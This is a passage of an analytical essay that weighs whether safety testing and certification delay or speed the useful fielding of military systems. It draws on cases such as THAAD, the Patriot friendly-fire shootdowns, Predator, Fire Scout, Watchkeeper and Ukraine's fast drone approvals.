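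If safety work speeds up fielding, systems developed in a rush should often have needed long repairs. THAAD, which shoots down ballistic missiles from the ground, is the usual example. The Pentagon awarded the contract in 1992 and testing began in 1995. Six attempts in a row to intercept a target failed, each for a different reason, including a contaminated battery, a connector that did not separate and a software error. Steckler writes that Lockheed, the manufacturer, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The missile then passed two tests, but the Pentagon cancelled the remaining flights, and flight testing stopped for five years while engineers completely redesigned the missile.

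Steckler dates the first fielding to 2008. The Army formally accepted the first two batteries only in fiscal year 2012, and did so conditionally because some faults still needed repair and some tests were incomplete. That was ten years behind the original schedule and two years behind the 2006 schedule. DOT&E also attributes part of the delay to a shortage of targets. After flight tests resumed in fiscal year 2006, the Missile Defense Agency could not develop targets fast enough, and two target failures prevented flight tests in 2008 and 2009.

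THAAD is good evidence that hasty engineering can delay a programme by years. It is weaker evidence about the effect of skipping tests, because the programme did test the missile and the tests found the faults. More careful factory inspection might have caught a contaminated battery before it ruined a flight. Lockheed's explanation deserves some weight because the company admitted to poor work in its own production, although blaming the rush may also have shifted some responsibility to the customer.

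ABIS, a biometric database that began as an urgent project, is a better comparison because nobody tested it independently under operational conditions in its first ten years. The military uses it to match fingerprints and other biometrics against records of known and potential enemies, which makes it closer to military AI than most of the systems in the 2014 study. From 2010 the Army tried four times to install an upgrade, and each time serious problems forced it to return to the old version. DOT&E blamed developmental tests that lacked rigour and realism, as well as poor control over software changes and a failure to enforce common standards.

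Two military commands then asked DOT&E to oversee an operational test. The Army completed the test in 2014 and replaced the old version. Programme officials told GAO that DOT&E had been "a positive forcing factor" in getting the system tested and deployed on time. The officials had little reason to flatter the testers, because the Army had argued with them about requirements and test plans. Better management may also have helped, but this case is the most direct support in these studies for the claim that testing can get a working system to its users sooner.

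The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, is evidence for both sides. The Navy awarded the contract in 2012 in response to an urgent request, and the aircraft flew a year later. The Pentagon cleared it for operations in 2019, after six more years of development and assessment. A critic could reasonably call that a failure to meet an urgent need. But Steckler reports that accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, so the aircraft still had serious problems after that work. The Navy decided to retire it in 2024.

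Replicator was a more recent attempt to field weapons quickly. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 and promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small flying munitions that circle until the operator picks a target and then dive into it. They cost about $100,000 each, while most of the expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

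Steckler links Replicator to poor testing, writing that the programme fielded the Switchblade fairly quickly but that limited initial testing had left the munition unprepared for Russian jamming in Ukraine. Replicator's haste can't have caused those problems, because the United States was already sending Switchblades to Ukraine in 2022, the year before Replicator began. At most, the Pentagon failed to learn from the problems when it chose what to buy, though the manufacturer may have improved the munition by then. Insufficient testing is also only one possible explanation. If the military had written the original requirements with a less capable enemy in mind, the Switchblade could have passed every test and still failed against Russian jamming.

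Replicator's shortfall in drones has simpler explanations. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler that bureaucratic hurdles were a key cause. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the drones, and some of its members may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its warhead. American industry also struggled to build drones in large numbers. This evidence doesn't show that safety work held Replicator back, or that more safety work would have helped.

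A US Navy drone boat stalled during a test off California in 2025 and another ran into it, Reuters reported that August. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error. The Navy was trying to acquire the boats quickly, so haste may have contributed, but trials are meant to reveal such problems before crews depend on the boats in combat.

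A list of rushed systems that went wrong leaves out the successes, just as a list of late programmes does. LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone, flew in combat less than a year after its maker won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. Its designers had copied the Iranian Shahed, which Russia had already used in large numbers. A proven design probably has fewer serious faults for a long test to find.

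Testing can also fit into an urgent deployment. In March 2008 the defense secretary ordered the Army to send surveillance drones to the wars quickly, and the first Gray Eagle unit deployed in July 2009. Testers observed the quick-reaction units during their required pre-deployment training. According to DOT&E, this added no time to the schedule. Testers learned how reliable the drones were and where they fell short, and the units performed in the field much as expected from the tests. The formal production decision still came four years late because of changed requirements and the demand for drones in combat.

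### Delivery times in 2026

Most American weapons still take so long to develop that the length of the final test makes only a modest difference. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Pentagon's major programmes expect to take just over 12 years on average from their start until a first unit can use the system. The 43 programmes that had already reached that point took an average of 11 years. The 12-year average leaves out six programmes that have not set a new date, most of them because of long delays, so the real figure is probably higher. A year of operational testing would be about a twelfth of a 12-year programme, but it would triple the wait for a drone that a company can design in six months.

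GAO lists immature technology, software deficiencies and poor test results among the reasons for the latest delays in US weapons programmes. The Pentagon's faster route for new weapons is supposed to take no more than five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with technologies that their developers had not yet shown to work in realistic conditions. Eight of those programmes are still on the route, and seven of them have technologies that need further development before they can be fielded. Starting a programme before its technologies have been shown to work may therefore not help it finish sooner.

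OCX, the new ground control system for GPS satellites, had been in development for more than 13 years and had cost more than $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. GAO had warned in 2019 that its developers were not acting on user feedback and that the list of unresolved problems was growing. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered the faster route with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. But it is a new version of an aircraft the Air Force has flown since the 1970s, so its developers faced fewer unknowns than most.

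## Operators' trust and whether a delivered system is used

Operators who don't trust a delivered system may switch it off, leave it at base or use it only for trivial tasks, and their commanders may forbid them to fire it. Safety work that earns trust before delivery can therefore lead to effective use sooner, even if it delays delivery.

The Navy deployed engineering models of ATFLIR, a pod that its jets carry to aim laser-guided bombs, so that pilots would have something sooner. According to DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2003*, the lasers were too unreliable, and commanders decided not to use the pods in combat over Afghanistan. DOT&E reports that improved pods later supported dozens of laser-guided weapons in Iraq, all successfully. The early delivery didn't give crews over Afghanistan a pod they could use, though engineers may have learned from it what to fix.

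The Army had a similar experience with Spider, a networked landmine system. Early tests measured whether Spider met its technical requirements but did little to assess whether soldiers could operate it. Soldiers could not operate it in operational tests in 2007 and 2009. The Army still rushed 66 systems to units in 2009, and DOT&E notes that the units reported only limited use. Spider passed its operational test in November 2012, after the Army improved the software and the training. The limited use suggests, but does not establish, that units avoided Spider because it was hard to operate, since some may have had little need for a minefield.

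Units also abandon equipment for reasons that safety work could not have changed. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache helicopters with Shadow surveillance drones, but some units began leaving the Shadows behind when they went to war. One company commander told Steckler that other surveillance aircraft in the country were more reliable and more lethal. More testing would not have made an ageing drone competitive. Official support for a system is also poor evidence that soldiers use it. The Army kept the pairing until 2025, and in 2021 named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

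### How the Patriot lost permission to fire

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot air-defence system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. That changed after crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army Research Laboratory engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how apparent success in that war made the Army complacent about automation.

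In 2002 an upgraded Patriot did not meet all of its key requirements in its operational test. The Pentagon deferred the full-rate production decision, but the Army kept buying missiles and took the system to war in Iraq the next year. The test results had also indicated that the Patriot would do well against simple ballistic missiles, and it did. The Defense Science Board (2005), which investigated the Patriot's performance, found that crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Testing contributed to this record. An early trial exposed a software fault that kept the system from firing two missiles in quick succession, and engineers corrected it. DOT&E reports that crews in Iraq used such double shots successfully against two missiles.

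Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both of its crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement, but several other things had gone wrong, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault and did not answer the battery's signal. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal, and its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

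The sources disagree about how long that crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, and adds that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. The remedy depends on which figure is right, because a well-trained crew could do a good deal of checking in a minute but would have to rely on the computer if it had only ten seconds.

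Within days, commanders improvised a safeguard that contributed to the next accident. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before a missile was fired. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile found no ballistic missile and instead homed in on a Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

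Hawley writes that after the second shootdown the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific authorisation from its controllers, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in practice the order took the Patriot out of combat.

In his account for CNAS, Scharre calls the loss of trust "even more catastrophic" than the shootdowns. That is hard to accept as a description of what happened, because the shootdowns killed three airmen, while Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for the Patriot to stop. But nobody could have been sure of that when the Air Force imposed the restriction. If more missiles had come, the troops would have lacked a defence that had stopped at least eight of the previous nine.

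Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar limits were still in place, 14 years after the war. Part of that may be sensible policy, but it suggests that restoring trust can take longer than fixing software. Lost trust adds to R, the time it takes to get a working system back into use after a fault appears in service. Suppose that users of the costly system in the earlier arithmetic refuse to rely on it for a year after its repair. R rises from 24 months to 36, and the six-month test saves an average of 7.2 months instead of 2.4. This assumes that users don't lose trust over faults that engineers fixed before delivery.

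### What the tests had and had not predicted

The Army had repeated warnings about the Patriot's errors. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but software upgrades did not fully solve the problem and operators did not learn about it in training. The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor performance of the friend-or-foe identification equipment was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown it. The board was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of DOT&E, who said that tests in the early 1990s had found communications problems that made it harder to tell friend from foe.

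Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode. He has an interest in showing that he was right, but a senior specialist on the Army's investigation team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

The Army assumed that operators could catch the computer's mistakes, but Hawley found that nobody had tested this assumption. Testers treated soldiers' performance as secondary and relied heavily on questionnaires. He argues that operators who are new to a system are poor judges of it because they are unaware of the gaps in their own knowledge.

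The large number of flights made the problem worse. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the invasion, and the Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. A test with a few hundred flights would probably have produced no shootdown, though it could still have revealed the misclassifications that lead to one. The Army general who asked for Hawley's study was worried that two of the Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. That percentage measures how often a launch was a mistake, while the rate per flight is closer to the risk a pilot faced each time they flew.

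The Patriot case therefore supports only part of the argument for safety work. It shows that commanders will withdraw a system that kills their own side, but not that skipping tests caused the withdrawal. The Army had run the tests and then failed to act on much of what they revealed, so more testing of the same kind might have changed nothing.

A test can help even when there is no time for a repair, provided that the results reach the users, because crews who know where a system is weak can rely on it elsewhere. Field trials before the invasion of Iraq had shown that some weapons might be vulnerable to degraded GPS signals, and testers passed quick results to the forces there. For a planned deployment of Stryker armoured vehicles to Iraq, the Army tested every armour configuration in the brigade and applied interim measures to the ones that failed.

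After 2003, the Army revised the Patriot's software, added a larger command post to oversee firing decisions and began to train crews on incidents like those in Iraq. It also ran limited operational tests of each major software release. Hawley's team took part in one in 2006 and found that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still too frequent. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. Hawley writes that the request to release the software mostly ignored these problems. In fiscal year 2014, DOT&E still recommended better training to prepare Patriot operators for combat.

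### A system designed not to annoy pilots

The Air Force did better with software that takes control of the aircraft from the pilot. In 2014 it began equipping F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the predicted flight path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. Its designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding the collision third. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would soon switch off a system that took over on every low pass, so it waits until almost the last moment when it can still save the aircraft. It has saved more than ten pilots, including at least one who had lost consciousness.

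Waiting so long leaves less margin for an error in the map or the predicted path. The designers accepted that risk because a more cautious system would have protected nobody if pilots refused to fly with it. In this case, limiting what the software may do made it easier to accept, as Hicks and others claim safety work does in general. But weapons have to meet a higher standard of trust, because a needless Patriot launch can kill a crew, while a needless pull-up usually delays a pilot by a few seconds.

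### Updating a warship during a fight

A unit can lose some of its trust in software whenever the software changes. In 2024, while US warships were fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni movement attacking ships in the Red Sea, one captain postponed an AI software update. A captain might do this without distrusting AI, because the crew knows the faults of its current software and can work around them, but would have to discover a new version's faults while under missile attack.

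One remedy is to have another crew find the problems first. Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) reports that the Abraham Lincoln carrier strike group tested changes to Aegis, the combat system on US destroyers, before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East. An official said the changes brought "a significant increase in capability" but would not describe them.

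Crews in the Red Sea accepted rapid changes. By January 2025 they had used a feedback loop for quick updates 55 times in 15 months, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). That count doesn't separate new software from new tactics, and a captain can reverse tactics more easily than software. When a captain chooses to wait before using an update, faster approval saves no time, but evidence that the update worked on a similar ship might shorten the wait.

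### Trust without good reason

Soldiers can also trust a system too much, as the Patriot's crews did. Hawley describes a culture in which they learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". He calls the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine that leads people to stop monitoring it and do what it recommends. The crews' excessive trust contributed to the accidents that made the Air Force distrust the Patriot. A high rate of use therefore doesn't prove that a system deserves it, since good luck in the system's first war could produce the same rate.

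Units under fire do not always wait for certification. Ukrainian soldiers readily try new drones and discard the ones that fail, and American staff used the Maven targeting software heavily in the war with Iran because it let them process targets much faster. These cases are a serious objection to the claim that armed forces will leave untested AI unused, since people will use a tool that is useful enough.

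The objection is strongest where users can see a failure and survive it. A soldier whose cheap drone loses its way learns of the problem immediately and loses little. Users can't do the testing themselves when faults are rare and deadly. A Patriot crew could work for weeks without encountering the error that would kill a friendly pilot, so its experience gave it false confidence.

It is less certain that training can teach people to trust a system the right amount. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, an Atlantic Council report partly funded by several technology companies, Daniels (2026) treats building trust as a separate task from acquiring AI. He recommends testing AI in battlefield conditions absent from its training data, and educating troops to use it with "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt". Hawley is more pessimistic. After 35 years with the Patriot, he concluded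 that people are very poor at supervising a machine that is nearly always right, and he was no longer sure what adequate training would mean.

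## When approval and certification are themselves the delay

A unit that distrusts a system it already has may leave it unused. Critics of slow approval worry instead about systems that units want but an office will not yet release. The clearest evidence for their view would be a sound system that sat in storage for years while the approval process found nothing wrong with it. Drones are a good place to look for such a case, because armed forces often needed them urgently and regulators had little experience with them.

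### Eight years for the Fire Scout

The Navy's unmanned MQ-8C Fire Scout helicopter took eight years to get from an urgent request in 2011 to clearance for operations in June 2019. The request came from US Special Operations Command, according to DOT&E. The Navy already flew a smaller version, the MQ-8B, which could stay in the air for four or five hours. The MQ-8C put much of the same equipment into a larger Bell helicopter and could fly for 10 to 12 hours.

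The Fire Scout's operational test ran from April 2018 to March 2019, only about 11 months of the eight years. Much of the rest had little to do with safety. USNI News' *Navy Zeroes Fire Scout Buy, Future Program Unclear* (2014) reports that the Navy stopped buying the helicopters because it planned to fly them from a class of small warships that the defense secretary had just cut from 52 to 32. The Navy also seems to have dropped its plan to buy some specifically for special operations forces, whose urgent request had started the project.

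Spreading the same development costs over a smaller fleet makes each aircraft more expensive. In 2014 the rise in unit cost triggered a legally required review, and the Pentagon restructured the Fire Scout programme. The Department of Defense's *MQ-8 Fire Scout Unmanned Aircraft System* (2019) shows that the Pentagon approved the MQ-8C's formal requirements only in November 2016, three years after the first flight, and its production in June 2017. Poor test planning may also have caused delays. In 2012 the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) had warned that the test plan dated from 2007 and contained no clear path to completing the tests.

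The wait hurt commanders less than the dates suggest, because they could use the MQ-8B for some of the work. It flew from frigates in support of an urgent request from Africa Command. It also flew over Afghanistan, and by the end of 2019 it had more than 17,000 operational flight hours. But it was unreliable, and its deployments caused a critical shortage of spare parts. Commanders also lacked a drone that could stay up twice as long.

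DOT&E reports that in the new version's operational test, the aircraft was unreliable, its camera performed poorly and its video link was inconsistent. The Navy and DOT&E both judged the new version not effective, not suitable and not able to survive a cyberattack. The Navy had declared it operational anyway in June 2019, three months before DOT&E's report came out.

Even then the fleet didn't use the MQ-8C for another two and a half years. The programme manager explained in Seapower's *Radar Integration Determined Deployment Timing of Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout* (2022) that the fleet preferred the old helicopter with a radar to the new helicopter without one. The MQ-8C first deployed in December 2021, after engineers fitted the radar. DOT&E's *MQ-8C Fire Scout* judged the radar version not effective or suitable either. The Navy planned to finish disposing of its MQ-8Cs in fiscal year 2026.

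So the Fire Scout is weak evidence that testing delays good systems. It is better evidence that a slow process can still give users little protection, because the Navy spent eight years on an urgent request and then cleared an aircraft with serious known faults.

### The Predator went to war without approval

The Predator, an armed reconnaissance drone and the forerunner of the Reaper, has a stronger reputation for having been unfairly judged by testers. The Wilson Quarterly's *Transforming the Pentagon* summarises the complaint of Eliot Cohen, a scholar of military strategy, that a "perfection-oriented" test office declared the drone not "operationally effective or suitable" while it was succeeding in Afghanistan in the autumn of 2001.

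DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) contains that verdict, which rests on a test in October 2000. The Air Force wanted the drones to cover a battlefield 400 nautical miles away 75 percent of the time, but the test data suggested they could manage 60 percent. Their errors in locating targets were about twice the permitted size. They needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average, although the Air Force planned flights of at least 20 hours. Rain interfered with several missions.

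Yet the report did not make any unit wait for a Predator. The drone had flown over Bosnia in 1995 and Kosovo in 1999, and the Air Force had already bought all 12 systems it planned to own, each with four aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002) notes that the Predator had still not officially reached initial operational capability in March 2002. Formal approval lagged first use by at least seven years, but this did not keep the drone out of any of these campaigns.

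DOT&E explained that the Predator succeeded in war despite failing its test because commanders in the field kept it within its known limits and crews found ways around many of its faults. The testers measured it against more demanding requirements, which the Air Force had written. The Air Force's own testers took part in the same test and called the drone effective, "but not without limitations and difficulties". One Air Force general told the magazine that he had read the critical report and found it interesting, "because it's working well with us".

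Cohen had a point about pass-or-fail verdicts. A commander choosing between a Predator and no Predator learns little from hearing that the aircraft fell short of a 75 percent target. Thomas Christie, who ran DOT&E at the time, partly conceded this in his introduction to the annual report. He wanted his office to tell decision-makers what a system could do so far, instead of only passing or failing it at the end of development.

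But the testers were right about the faults. At least three Predators crashed in the Afghan campaign, two of them because ice formed on their wings in cloud. They could have flown above the weather, but their cameras didn't produce good enough images from that height. The operational test had not included the Predator's anti-icing wings because the programme office had discovered an unsafe flight profile, and a commander had ruled out flying with them. The Air Force later began using the wings, though it did not say whether the drones that crashed had them.

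AccessWDUN (2002) reported that one in eight of the Air Force's Predators had crashed within six months, and that the president nonetheless requested 22 more in his budget. The request was reasonable because a Predator cost about $2.5 million and carried no crew. In October 2001, a Pentagon briefing published by the Federation of American Scientists described such drones as "attritable", meaning that the military could accept losing some, especially when the alternative was to lose a crewed aircraft.

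The best evidence for the critics is the Air Force's addition of Hellfire missiles to the Predator drone. In 2001 the Air Force fired 16 Hellfires from Predators at old tanks, and 12 hit directly. It told DOT&E that the work was only experimental and gave the office no test results. That November the CIA fired Hellfires from a Predator in combat and helped destroy an al-Qaeda compound near Kabul. The Predator's most important new ability was therefore used in war without any assessment from the operational testers. Air & Space Forces Magazine cautioned in 2002 that claims of its success might be overstated, but later forces plainly thought it worth having.

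Like the Predator, other systems have reached units despite a bad report. In fiscal year 2004 DOT&E found seven of the 14 systems it reported on unsuitable, and its director complained that more such systems were being fielded anyway. A bad DOT&E report embarrasses a programme but does not block fielding. Approvals such as airworthiness certification are a more serious obstacle because they can keep an aircraft on the ground.

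### Certified too late for Afghanistan

Britain's Watchkeeper, an unarmed reconnaissance drone, comes closer to what critics describe. The British Army ordered it from Thales, largely for use in Afghanistan. By 2015 it had cost £1.2 billion and was four years late, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Watchkeepers* (2015). A Thales spokesman partly blamed stricter British rules on aircraft safety and certification.

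The regulator gave the drone a provisional clearance in March 2014, the year Britain withdrew most of its forces from Afghanistan. The War Zone's *The UK Has Spent Nearly 15 Years Developing Watchkeeper Drones* (2018) reports that three Watchkeepers went there for a few weeks and flew 146 hours in total. The army had wanted the drone for this war but, because of the wait, fought almost all of it without one. British forces had Reapers in Afghanistan, but these belonged to the Royal Air Force, and an army unit could not count on getting one.

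Thales had an obvious interest in blaming the rules, and it said only that they had added to the delay, not by how much. The drone's later history suggests that the regulator had good reason to be careful. In January 2018 the defence ministry's top civil servant told Parliament that the Watchkeeper still lacked full clearance. When the government announced in November 2024 that it would scrap the fleet, Janes (2024) counted seven known losses among the 54 aircraft, of which the army was using only 11.

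Losing seven Watchkeeper drones in about a decade might be acceptable over empty desert, but it is harder to accept over Wales, where the army trained with them. A regulator could have cleared the drone early for the war zone and kept it away from British towns until it was more reliable. The provisional clearance of 2014 may have been an attempt at this, but it came too late to be of much use. In Army Technology's *Watchkeeper life ends in new wave of UK defence cuts*, an analyst said that by 2024 similar capabilities were available for a fraction of the cost.

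Germany's Euro Hawk never entered service. It was a version of the American Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, with German equipment for intercepting signals. The German defence ministry cancelled it in May 2013 after spending more than €500 million. Clearing it to fly in civil airspace would have cost up to €600 million more, with no guarantee of success.

The certification rule fitted Euro Hawk badly, but it addressed a real danger. Airspace rules rely on a pilot who can see other aircraft and steer away from them. Euro Hawk had no pilot on board, and no automatic system that regulators accepted as a substitute. American Global Hawks had flown over Afghanistan since 2001, but there were few airliners in the war zone. The ministry could have asked what certification would require before it ordered the aircraft, and Germany's federal auditors criticised it for carrying on after it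 knew about the problem. Earlier safety work would not have got Euro Hawk into service sooner, but it could have saved several years and a good part of the money.

### Software and approved lists

Approval can delay even software that doesn't fly an aircraft. An authority to operate, the security approval for government software, covers a particular system on a particular network. If a unit wants the same program on another network, the official responsible for that network may ask for more evidence or repeat the review. Pentagon policy encourages officials to accept one another's reviews, but the official who signs the approval is still answerable for a breach.

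Requiring a full review of every new version suits software that seldom changes better than it suits AI. Suppose approval takes six months and a developer releases a better model every two. By the time a unit receives the approved model, three newer ones exist. If each of those also needs a full review, the unit is always at least six months behind, however good its developer is. A program that recognises vehicles could then miss those with camouflage the enemy adopted after the model was submitted for review.

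Checking for weaknesses can take much less time than that. In the Fire Scout's operational test, one team spent nine days looking for weaknesses in the aircraft's cyber defences, and another later spent 13 days attacking the whole system aboard a ship. Those 22 days were enough to establish that it could not survive a cyberattack. Repairs were slower, and DOT&E still gave the same verdict in 2024. When an approval takes many months, some of that time may therefore be paperwork waiting in a queue rather than anyone examining the software.

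Lists of approved products help buyers avoid repeating reviews. The Pentagon's Blue UAS list names small drones that have passed checks on cybersecurity and the origin of sensitive parts, so a unit can buy one without seeking an exemption. This saves time for those drones, but a unit that wants any other drone, even a better one, must either persuade the Pentagon to make an exception or wait for somebody to add it to the list.

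A soldier can't judge how well a drone flies from its absence from the list, because the list mainly guards against spying and dependence on China. Both risks are real, but Steckler notes that many drones on the list still contain Chinese motors, batteries and controllers. He also quotes a manufacturer who said that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because of the limits on Chinese components in weapons. That is one company's estimate and probably an extreme one. Still, if the limits raise prices, a unit can buy fewer drones, even if each purchase goes through quickly.

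### Old rules, long queues and one-sided blame

These delays have different causes, and a reform that cures one may do nothing for another.

Airworthiness rules were written for crewed aircraft, where an engine failure can kill the people on board. If a small drone's engine fails over a battlefield, the army loses only the drone. Applying the crewed standard to it adds months to qualification and prevents very little harm. The remedy is to base the standard on the harm a crash could do, so that the same drone might need little approval to fly over a trench and a great deal to fly over a city. Adding inspectors would speed up approval but leave the wrong standard in place.

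A queue can cause a long delay even if the rule is right and the review is short. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in turn. If a review takes s weeks on average and the reviewer is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait before the review starts is

s × u ÷ (1 − u)

The average wait for a two-week review is two weeks if the reviewer is busy half of the time, eight weeks at 80 percent, 18 weeks at 90 percent and 38 weeks at 95 percent. A manager may think a reviewer who is busy 95 percent of the time is a good use of a salary, but units wait nine months for two weeks of work. Adding a second reviewer to the office that is 90 percent busy cuts the average wait from 18 weeks to about half a week without making any review less careful.

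Real offices are more complicated, since urgent cases are reviewed first and some reviews take far longer than others. But the model helps explain why small staff cuts can cause large delays, and why an approval system can seem to collapse suddenly as demand for drones grows.

The way the Pentagon paid for its test ranges made this kind of scarcity worse. Christie writes in his introduction that weapons programmes had to cover part of the ranges' overheads as well as the cost of their own tests. Programme managers responded by testing less. The ranges then had to recover their overheads from fewer tests, which made each one more expensive. At the rate of investment at the time, renewing the ranges' equipment would have taken about 70 years, compared with 17 in good commercial practice. Christie had an interest in a bigger budget, but he also accepted part of the critics' case, writing that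 faster testing would get good weapons to the forces sooner and that the ranges had to be able to support a reasonable schedule.

Fear of blame can slow an approval even when the rule is sensible and there is no backlog. Suppose an official can approve a drone today, with a 2 percent chance of a serious accident, or ask for another month of analysis that would lower the chance to 1.5 percent. For the unit, a month without the drone may well be worse than the extra half a percentage point of risk. But an accident would lead to an investigation that names the official, whereas a month's delay would not. The official will probably ask for the analysis, and may ask for more when it arrives.

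Steckler describes an institution in which each failure or cost overrun led to new rules, and enforcing them produced a culture that rewards compliance above everything else. Promotions favour people who avoid failure over those who achieve an unexpected success. This is an insider's judgement rather than a measurement, and it is hard to test because a cautious official can nearly always give a technical reason for the delay.

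### Recording the "risk of inaction"

In November 2026 the Pentagon tried to make officials answerable for delay as well. Small drones had been flying over American bases without permission, in some cases reportedly in coordinated swarms, and commanders needed approval to buy and use equipment to bring them down. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 5 November. In it, Hegseth tells senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones.

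"Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions," Hegseth wrote in the memo, which is meant to speed up approvals that had long been slow. The memo keeps legal review, and officials must still send completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel, now through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected version also removed a line under which a deputy general counsel would have helped coordinate a review before fielding. It isn't clear whether that review has been dropped or whether other lawyers will now handle it.

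The memo makes it easier to blame officials for delay, because an official who delays a request will now leave a record that somebody outside the office will see. The memo adds no reviewers, so a queue would remain, but the reports could at least show the task force where the queues are. They would be more useful for this if they also recorded how long each request waited and why.

The reason for a refusal matters because some refusals are right. A powerful jammer beside an airport could interfere with airliners, so an official who forbids it may prevent an accident without anyone knowing. Under the memo, that refusal is recorded in the same category as a form left unread for a month. If officials have to explain every refusal but never an approval that ends badly, they will have more reason to fear blame for refusing than for approving, the reverse of the old imbalance. A fairer record would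 also include the faults and accidents that followed quick approvals.

Some past refusals to field a system were justified. In September 2000 President Clinton declined to deploy a national missile defence, after tests and simulations had failed to show that the whole system would work. DOT&E supported more testing, and the missile defence office continued developing the system. No missile attack came in the meantime, and the delay gave engineers time to work on an unproven design, though critics could argue that even an unreliable defence might have deterred an attacker.

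The M16 rifle shows what can happen when nobody refuses approval. The military rushed it to Vietnam, where Marines had to fight with a rifle that was highly prone to failure. The problem was still remembered in 2001, when Senator John Warner told Christie at his confirmation hearing that the country did not need another one like it. A soldier whose rifle jams in a firefight can't wait for the next version, so a rifle is a worse candidate for quick approval than a drone that its operator can throw away.

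## Ukraine: approving drones in weeks

Ukrainian pilots treat drones as disposable and use about 9,000 a day, by Steckler's count. Ukraine has also cut the time it takes to approve a new model from years to weeks, so its war with Russia is probably the best evidence so far of what happens when an army gives up much of its formal qualification process. Soldiers got useful weapons sooner, but many of those weapons didn't work until someone at the front repaired or modified them.

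### From two years to ten days

In late 2022 Oleksii Reznikov, then defence minister, said that approving one or two drones used to take up to two years. His ministry had just approved seven in 30 days, and 19 more applications were pending, according to Egypt Independent's *Ukraine's army says its drone approval process has been streamlined*.

The government simplified the process again in autumn 2023. The defence ministry then announced that it had approved several models within days, as Ukrinform reported in *Ministry of Defense greenlights operation of several new drones*. Other manufacturers were still waiting. Mind.ua's *It started working* reports that the ministry had received 354 samples of weapons and equipment, approved 108 and was still studying 199.

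Ukraine's Ministry of Defence now promises to codify a new drone model within ten days if the manufacturer's paperwork is complete (*Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*).

These statements broadly support Steckler's figures of one to two years on average before 2022 and as little as two weeks now. But the comparison favors the new system. Reznikov gave two years as the upper limit, not the average. The ten days also start only when the file is complete, which requires the manufacturer to have already tested the drone. If the tests and paperwork take two months, the manufacturer waits about ten weeks in all. The old two years may have included some of that work, so the real reduction, though still large, could be smaller than it looks.

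Approvals have grown quickly. The ministry approved slightly more than 280 Ukrainian-made drone models in 2024 (Ukrinform, *Over 40 new unmanned aerial vehicles approved for use by Defense Forces*, 2025) and more than 550 drone models in 2025 (ArmyInform, *In 2025, the Ministry of Defense approved more than 1,300 domestic weapons*, 2026). In the first eight months of 2026 it approved 565, or more than two a day (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare*, 2026). Officials can hardly examine each one in depth at that rate, though many are probably variants of drones they already know.

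### Who tests a drone and who buys it

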